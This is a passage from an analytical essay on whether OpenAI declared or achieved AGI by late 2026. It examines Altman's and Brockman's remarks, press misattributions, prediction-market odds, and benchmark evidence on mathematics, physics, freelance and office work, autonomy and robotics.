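In the three months after the TIME article, Altman gave several interviews and Brockman presented Astra to the press. Brockman told reporters that he thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. He called this his personal view, but some outlets reported it as a company announcement.

### Altman on the Sources podcast

Heath's podcast interview with Altman came out on Sources on 1 September, two days before the launch of Astra. In it, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say it had arrived.

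The podcast came out six days after the TIME article, but both probably draw on the same conversations, so Altman may have dismissed the term "AGI" within hours of predicting that he would use it by December. If so, he attached little weight to the label even when he made the forecast, and the dismissal is not the retreat it sounds like.

Altman also said on the podcast that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. If he meant this, OpenAI might never formally declare AGI, even if everyone there believed they had built it. The lack of a declaration by 31 December would then be only weak evidence that his forecast was wrong.

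Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed that AGI was a marketing term. But he told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The need to raise money would give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI even if the declaration had no other effect.

In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". This could be true without OpenAI having AGI, because "many" capabilities could still leave out most kinds of work.

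### What Brockman said at the Astra briefing

Brockman's remarks on 3 September ranged from cautious to confident, and different outlets quoted different parts. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to the report by Lardinois that Siegler quotes. He then repeated an argument he had made to TIME, saying that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model".

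Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* reports that Brockman also said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He held this view himself. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

That goes further than his remark to TIME, which didn't commit him to saying that AGI had arrived, and further than Altman's "close, at least", published two days earlier. OpenAI's president and chief executive therefore gave slightly different answers in the same week.

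One possible reason is that they have different standards, especially for learning. Altman had said in July that GPT-5.6 couldn't learn continuously in real time. Brockman seems to care less about how a system learns. Stratechery interviewed him before the launch and published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* the day after it. The interviewer asked whether AGI would be a language model that could learn continuously. Brockman replied that what mattered was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system did this by changing its weights or by writing notes in a scratchpad, and said that the scratchpad had worked surprisingly well.

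Astra can keep notes during long tasks, so it may already meet Brockman's standard for learning. Altman might reply that notes are a poor substitute for practice. A new bookkeeper who forgot everything overnight could look up a client's tax number in her notes the next morning, but she might never learn to spot suspicious invoices.

In the same interview, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a point when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Someone with this view can sincerely think that AGI is here and still see no event to announce.

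This may explain why he didn't answer yes or no when someone at the briefing asked about a formal declaration, and instead called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had also used the word "spiritual" in February to take back his claim to have basically built AGI. In both cases, the word let the speaker keep the claim exciting without having to defend it as literally true.

Brockman then closed the briefing with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era," which isn't a claim that a particular system is AGI. People usually date the space age from the launch of Sputnik in 1957, more than three years before anyone went to space. An AGI era could likewise begin with a system that isn't quite AGI.

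### How a personal belief became a company claim

On the day of the launch, Siegler predicted that every headline would be Brockman's closing line. He was nearly right, but the headlines often misattributed it. Axios's headline credited the line to OpenAI, though the article explains that Brockman "personally believes" OpenAI has reached AGI and that he leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) also attributes to OpenAI the statement that Astra marks the beginning of the AGI era, while the article names Brockman as the speaker.

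Both articles also shorten Brockman's remark to "I think it might be about this model." In the full version, he was guessing which model people would pick when they looked back in a couple of years. Without the first half, he seems to be describing what Astra is today.

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) names the right speaker but reports that he told journalists Astra "qualifies" as AGI, although it also quotes him leaving that question to the reader. It quotes his own view as "I think we're there", without the words "for me personally". He may have said it twice in slightly different words, but the shorter version sounds more like a company position.

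The biggest change came three days after the briefing, when Kagi News (2026), which summarises stories from other outlets, wrote that OpenAI had said Astra "had crossed the threshold known as artificial general intelligence" and followed this with the definition from OpenAI's charter. In the reported remarks, Brockman had given a personal opinion about a concept he called fuzzy, and he hadn't tied it to the charter. A reader of the Kagi summary would naturally conclude that OpenAI had tested Astra against its charter and announced that it had passed.

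Forlini made a different error, writing that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The charter requires only "most". Forlini's wording makes Brockman's claim look absurd, since Astra can't lay bricks, for example, but the claim is at least arguable under the charter's definition.

These outlets were mistaken to attribute the crossing of a threshold to OpenAI, because Brockman, its president, had just been asked for a formal declaration and hadn't given one. They could fairly attribute his slogan to the company, since he used it to launch a product at a briefing OpenAI had organised and had presumably planned it as his closing line. Franzen's account of the launch likewise attributed to OpenAI the view that Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, which may be another version of Brockman's remarks.

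OpenAI sometimes makes formal claims about its progress. It gave a definition and measurements when it announced the AI research intern, on the day of the Kagi News summary, but Brockman gave neither in his remarks about AGI.

Other people's statements added to the impression that somebody had officially declared AGI. On the Monday after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, and he also gains from the excitement because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose video-game test Brockman had cited as a sign of Astra's progress, called Astra meaningful progress but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

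Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that announcing an AGI era means much more, culturally and commercially, than reporting a benchmark score. That seems right, and it also makes the slogan convenient for OpenAI, since it is hard to imagine what would disprove it, unlike a benchmark score.

### Altman from September to December

On 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman. She described AGI as the point at which AI outperforms humans at "most economically viable work" and asked whether he agreed. According to Fortune, he said "Yes" but added that many people define AGI very differently.

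Shontell's wording is close to the charter's, except that it uses "viable" and doesn't require the systems to be highly autonomous. This makes it more likely that Altman had something like the charter's definition in mind in August. But he may just have been agreeing with a reasonable summary of OpenAI's mission, without having applied it to any particular system.

He didn't apply it to Astra. He warned against focusing too much on "the pedantic: Are we there? Are we not there?" and said that extremely capable models were what mattered. Saying that OpenAI was there would have come close to a declaration and made his own December date look odd, while saying that it wasn't would have contradicted Brockman, who had said the opposite eight days earlier.

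Altman also told Shontell that OpenAI's stock listing was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). In December, OpenAI's lawyers might therefore be preparing the documents for the listing, and they would probably advise against declaring AGI then.

By late October, the discussion had moved on to superintelligence. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists the chapters of Altman's interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They cover software bugs, the isolation of AI models during tests, mathematics, swarms of agents and the cost of computing. None is about AGI, which fits Altman's description of how people at OpenAI talk.

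On 6 December, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast episode in which Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) covered the interview for Newsweek the next day in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In July, Altman had said that we were already in the singularity. He probably uses the word loosely, as he does "AGI", since the two statements taken literally would mean that the singularity moved further away while AI was solving several famous mathematical problems.

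He said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI models can become relative to people, so that people can still understand them and predict the future reasonably well. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wasn't very confident that a company could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

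Altman thought a limit on self-improvement was more important than a rule that would let everybody use new models before the company uses them for automated research. The limit would apply to what an internal AGI does inside the company, while the rule would address the worry that OpenAI keeps its best system to itself. He didn't think the limits had to be permanent, because he expects people to become smarter too.

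Sanders wrote about superintelligence, the singularity and Altman's predictions but did not mention any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. An article on those subjects would almost certainly have mentioned a formal declaration from the previous few weeks, so OpenAI had probably not made one by 7 December.

### Beliefs, slogans and declarations

Only a formal declaration would commit OpenAI to the claim that it has built AGI. Executives who say they believe this are speaking only for themselves, and a company slogan doesn't make a claim that anyone could check.

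| Date in 2026 | Speaker and occasion | What he said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Altman, Sources podcast | AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least" | A hedged belief |
| 3 September | Brockman, Astra briefing | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | A belief |
| 3 September | Brockman, asked about a formal declaration | AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept" | Neither a yes nor a no |
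| 3 September | Brockman, end of the briefing | "Welcome to the AGI era" | A slogan |
| 4 September | Brockman, Stratechery | AGI is "this blurry thing" | A comment on the term |
| 11 September | Altman, Fortune | Agrees with a version of the charter's definition | A belief about the definition |
| 6 December | Altman, Andreessen Horowitz podcast | We are "on the eve of the singularity" | A belief about a later stage |

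Brockman's "I do think we're there" comes closest to a declaration, because a company's president can normally speak for the company. He was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and a "yes" would have been hard to call anything but a declaration. He gave an evasive answer instead, so his remark remains a statement of belief.

None of these remarks confirms the forecast that Altman gave TIME. Brockman was giving his own opinion about a product, while Altman's forecast was about an internal system. Altman's "sort of" was about current models and is weaker than what he said he expected by December.

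### Bets on an announcement

On Kalshi, an American prediction market, people can bet on whether OpenAI will declare AGI. A contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents suggests that traders see a chance of roughly 15%.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows prices from the spring of 2026, well before the TIME interview, for Kalshi's question about OpenAI. The prices imply a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Despite the question's title, the contracts depend only on whether OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, even if the claim is false, and OpenAI is the source for verifying the outcome.

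The prices also imply that the yearly chance of an announcement, if none had come already, stayed about the same. If OpenAI made no announcement in 2026, the chance of one in 2027 was 11/85, or about 13%. If it made none in 2027 either, the chance over the next two years was 18/74, or 24%, which is also about 13% a year. Traders seem to have treated an announcement as something that could come at almost any time, rather than as the result of a technical schedule they could predict.

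A second market question, described in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers announcements by any company and has stricter rules. The company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and describing a system as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. Traders gave such an announcement a 64% chance before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031, according to undated prices.

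Altman's "AGI-like" remark about Astra would clearly not qualify under the stricter rules. "Welcome to the AGI era" shouldn't qualify either, because it doesn't say OpenAI has achieved anything. "I do think we're there" is explicit enough, but Brockman gave it as a personal view, so it probably isn't an official announcement. The rules for the OpenAI question are shorter and leave more room for argument, but a trader seeking a payout would have trouble explaining why Brockman hadn't simply said yes.

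The bets and Altman's forecast could easily have different outcomes. If he told a podcast host on 20 December that OpenAI had a system in its data center that he would call AGI, his forecast as worded would have come true, but a bet on an official announcement could still lose.

The spring price is a poor guide to the chance of an announcement in the last weeks of the year. Suppose it dates from late April, and a trader then thought an announcement equally likely on any day until 31 December. If none had come by 7 December, the same trader would put the chance for the remaining 24 days at about 2%. Altman's forecast is a reason to raise that estimate, since he named the end of the year and might want to be seen to be right. But he also said that declaring AGI wouldn't matter, and a company planning to sell shares in 2027 has good reasons not to make an announcement.

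## Whether AI systems of late 2026 meet the definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, so an announcement could settle a bet without showing that OpenAI's systems meet the definition. By early December 2026, AI had solved several famous problems in mathematics, but OpenAI's models still fell short of professionals most of the time in the most realistic tests of paid work.

Most of this evidence is about models that people can buy, while Altman's forecast was about an internal system, which is probably more capable. OpenAI's best internal system can presumably do anything GPT-6 Astra can, and it might succeed at tasks where Astra fails.

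### Inventing things that matter

Altman's emphasis on invention is the standard for AGI that AI has most clearly met.

In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if you could stretch and bend one into the other without tearing it. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, which roughly means that calculus works the same way on both. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere that has the right topology but doesn't match smoothly. One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely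 many, which goes beyond the Lean proof.

The model built on earlier human work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which uses "lasagna modules", a tool Morrison had defined years earlier with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. (Lean has checked the other proof.) Human mathematicians also build on each other's tools, so this hardly disqualifies the result as an invention. But the proof doesn't show whether an AI would have come up with the tool.

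OpenAI had released other major results in late November. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, wrote that two of them settled the field's two big open problems. One is a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan when the costs and limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. The number of arithmetic steps in the new algorithm doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

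Anthropic and then OpenAI also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table by almost the same formula. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

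These results matter to mathematicians, but their economic value is unclear. OpenAI's work on proteins is closer to practical use. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

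An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. But binding is only an early step toward a drug, and specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. That number has little bearing on this standard, since Altman talked about inventing things that matter and didn't say the models had to do it reliably. It is more relevant to the charter's definition, because few employers would pay for work that succeeds one time in a thousand.

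### Outperforming experts at calculations

The best evidence that AI can outperform experts at part of their job comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems that physicists supplied from current research, none with a published answer. In one, the agent has to redo a calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, in four dimensions instead of five. A physicist who worked on the original calculation needed about a day, and other experts would have needed several.

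GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness with internet access, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Without the internet, it got 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without the internet. At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the physicists rechecked those problems and found that the errors were in their own solutions.

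Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each problem. With 50 problems, a score of 98% is consistent with a true success rate of about 89% to almost 100%. Some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their own problems. No physicists took the test under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's. But the corrected solutions suggest that experts wouldn't have scored 100% either, and no physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of the problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

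That is a small part of a physicist's job, though. Somebody first has to find a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. In the group's experience, agents aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. When asked for new problems, they tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit they can't quantify these observations and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

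In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, Astra averaged only 1.7 hours and $27 at its highest effort setting, much less than a physicist would charge for a day. So even when cost is considered, AI meets the charter's "outperform humans" criterion on well-defined calculations and proofs, but most people are paid to do other work.

### Freelance projects and office work

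OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the economy. High scores on it were common by late 2026, but they may be misleading. Mercor, a company that makes expert-written tests for AI, extended GDPval with its own tasks. Mercor reported that five models from OpenAI's rivals scored between 79% and 86% on the original tasks but between 58% and 65% on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have learned from the original ones, which anyone can download.

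The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test, because it compares AI with professionals on work that clients commissioned. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Its 240 freelance projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. People compare each AI's work with what the professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

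| Model | Company | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |

The first three figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the others, which Anthropic published in November. When the test came out, about a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%.

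OpenAI's rate more than tripled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra still did worse than the professional on almost four out of five projects. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do somewhat better. OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer work in many professions, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

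The Remote Labor Index probably understates how well AI does computer work, because many of its projects involve 3D models, animation, architecture or audio, and an AI that fails at these may still do other work well, such as writing a contract. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen.

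However, the automation rate doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt had cost the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by 15.8%), almost five times the median project's value. Many attempts must have cost less, and later models succeed more often. But a client would also have to check which deliverables were good enough to use.

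Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting on average 65% of what the graders were looking for (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a smaller trial that February, AI had failed every task. Epoch later ran the test again with six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026) reported in a follow-up that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

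Work that is 65% right can still save an employee hours if finding the missing 35% is quicker than starting from scratch. But an employee whose work always needed that much correction would probably lose the job. OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That may be true of some outputs, but the charter requires AGI to outperform humans.

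OpenAI does better in fields where AI is especially valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, finance and law, though it was weak at software engineering. The test omits industries like government and real estate by design. This suits a company deciding where to use an expensive model, but the result can't show whether AI is better than people at *most* valuable work.

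Scores are also higher for long tasks that mostly involve documents and spreadsheets. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best result on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, at 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. No OpenAI model was in the top five. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could replace a banker, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A banker also has to notice that a client is nervous, find out which of two spreadsheets is current, and remember what somebody promised two months earlier.

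### "Highly autonomous"

AI agents worked by themselves for much longer in 2026 than before, most impressively when rewriting large programs. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a project of about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with more than 800,000 lines of new code, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or around 15 cents a line.

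Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can give both the same input, compare the results and keep fixing the new one until they agree. An accountant deciding how to treat an unusual transaction has nothing like this to check against. Agents can also check their work on mathematical proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. About 1,000 agents worked on it, according to Hinchcliffe.

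A popular measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It works well for programming, where tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too, but not for the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that took professionals longer. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, like transcribing music, but finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. A long time horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence about how long an AI could run a shop or a payroll department.

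OpenAI's own figures are less impressive than the rewrites. In October, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI has used an AI agent to judge whether its research tasks succeeded, and AI judges can be too generous. One built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. To judge a 3D model properly, you have to open it in the right program and look around, which the AI workers were bad at.

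Running a business would be a harder test of autonomy, because nobody can list everything it involves in advance. The business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start one that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were planning to build. Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that he would have been impressed if a team of his students had come up with the plan. But he stopped the experiment before it could take anybody's money, partly because he worried that customers wouldn't get good value. He thought the business might work with a few hours of human help a week.

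AI systems partly meet the "highly autonomous" criterion. They can work for days without much help when a computer can check the result. For most other work, somebody still has to review what they did, and they are often bad at judging when to ask for help. When Mollick had Fable build a website about a literature course, the first version was accurate but boring, and the next was childish. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but hadn't noticed either one itself.

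### Easy questions and physical work

A system that outperforms people at most work should rarely fail at things almost anyone can do. Kelly and colleagues, researchers at Google, tested models on such things in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which consists of 544 questions that are easy for people. They adapted these from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But these five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

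The drop is about what we would expect if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on the job. A copywriter can throw away a bad slogan, but a pharmacist who misread one label in 30 would soon be fired. The exam concentrates on known weaknesses, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary questions.

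Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This fits the results of the Remote Labor Index, in which many projects are visual. The weakness also limits what AI can do in an office, where a lot of information comes in charts, scanned forms and photographs.

OpenAI's models are also uneven across subjects. When Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single scale, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Each task in Zapier's AutomationBench creates a small simulated company and gives the agent the kind of request an office worker might get. The score depends only on the company's data at the end, not on whether the agent says it has done the job. GPT-6.2 Astra had the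 best score on the human resources tasks, at only 43%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*.

AI has made progress on controlling robots, but mostly in preliminary tests. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial version of a robotics test and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% in a simulation where the model controls two robot arms. Both tests are far from jobs such as plumbing a house or lifting a patient out of bed. If "economically valuable work" includes physical work, as the charter's wording suggests, nobody has shown that OpenAI's systems outperform people at more than a small fraction of it.

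### More code, but few more releases

If AI were already very good at programming, one would expect much more software than has been released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

Slow adoption explains little of this particular gap, because the developers who wrote 180% more code had evidently adopted AI. Altman, who admits he expected companies to adopt AI faster, would probably still blame slow adoption for the gap.

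The gap isn't surprising if writing code was only part of their job. Suppose it makes up 36% of the work of getting a release out. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, releases happen

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast,

which is an increase of 30%. Even if writing code took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. At a firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI, a study of 802 of them found that the number of proposed code changes did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. So the extra code wasn't obviously worse. The study's title, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the work piled up.

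Slow adoption, in a broader sense, could still explain some of this. A firm might release far more if it let AI do most of the reviewing too, or reorganized its teams around agents. But downloads didn't keep up, which suggests a limit that no reorganization would remove, because people have only so much use for new apps.

Slow adoption better explains why AI has changed the whole economy so little. As of May 2026, seven of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* showed no evidence that AI was transforming the economy. Those figures predate Astra, and most companies had barely started to reorganize. Where AI is having an effect, it doesn't always replace people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing site Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

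However, slow adoption can't explain AI's failures in tests. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave agents the client's files, a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Most of the work still wasn't good enough, even though people's habits and office politics couldn't interfere.

### Whether this is "most economically valuable work"

The best case that OpenAI has reached "most" depends on counting only work done at a computer, and on counting tasks instead of whole jobs. Much of that work is writing, calculating, programming and handling documents, which AI does much better than the animation and 3D design in the Remote Labor Index. Mollick used a definition of this kind, which requires an AI to match most experts in the majority of mental work done on a computer. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. OpenAI's best internal system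 may be better than Fable 5.2, and it has produced mathematics that no person had managed.

AI is also improving fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled roughly every three months. If OpenAI's score kept doubling at that rate from GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% at its launch in September, it would reach 50% around the end of December, which is Altman's deadline. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting the trend far, since a percentage can't keep doubling, but reaching 50% would take only a little more than one doubling. An internal system could also be ahead of the released models.

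One problem with this case is that the charter requires AI to outperform people, while 50% on the Remote Labor Index would mean that AI matched or beat professionals on half of the projects. The projects also come with a clear brief and no colleagues, which makes them easier than most jobs. Mollick himself says that his definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

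The case is much weaker when physical work is counted. In the made-up economy described earlier, where 60% of wages went to computer work, an AI that could do no physical work would have to outperform people at over 83% of computer work to outperform them at most of the economy's work. Even the most favorable test of paid work cited here does not suggest that AI outperforms professionals at 83% of their work.

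The models OpenAI had released by early December therefore didn't meet the charter's definition if they are compared with professionals doing whole pieces of work. They might meet it if "most work" means most of the separate tasks people do at a computer, since a typical job contains dozens of small tasks, such as summarizing a report or fixing a formula, that AI does better and faster than the worker.

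The internal system is harder to judge. To outperform people at most computer work, it would have to be much better than GPT-6.2 Astra at the things OpenAI's published results cover least, like noticing its own mistakes and making sense of what it sees. OpenAI could give outsiders a much better idea of its abilities by letting Scale AI's judges compare its work with the professionals' on the same 240 projects. The comparison would take weeks and wouldn't reveal how the system works.
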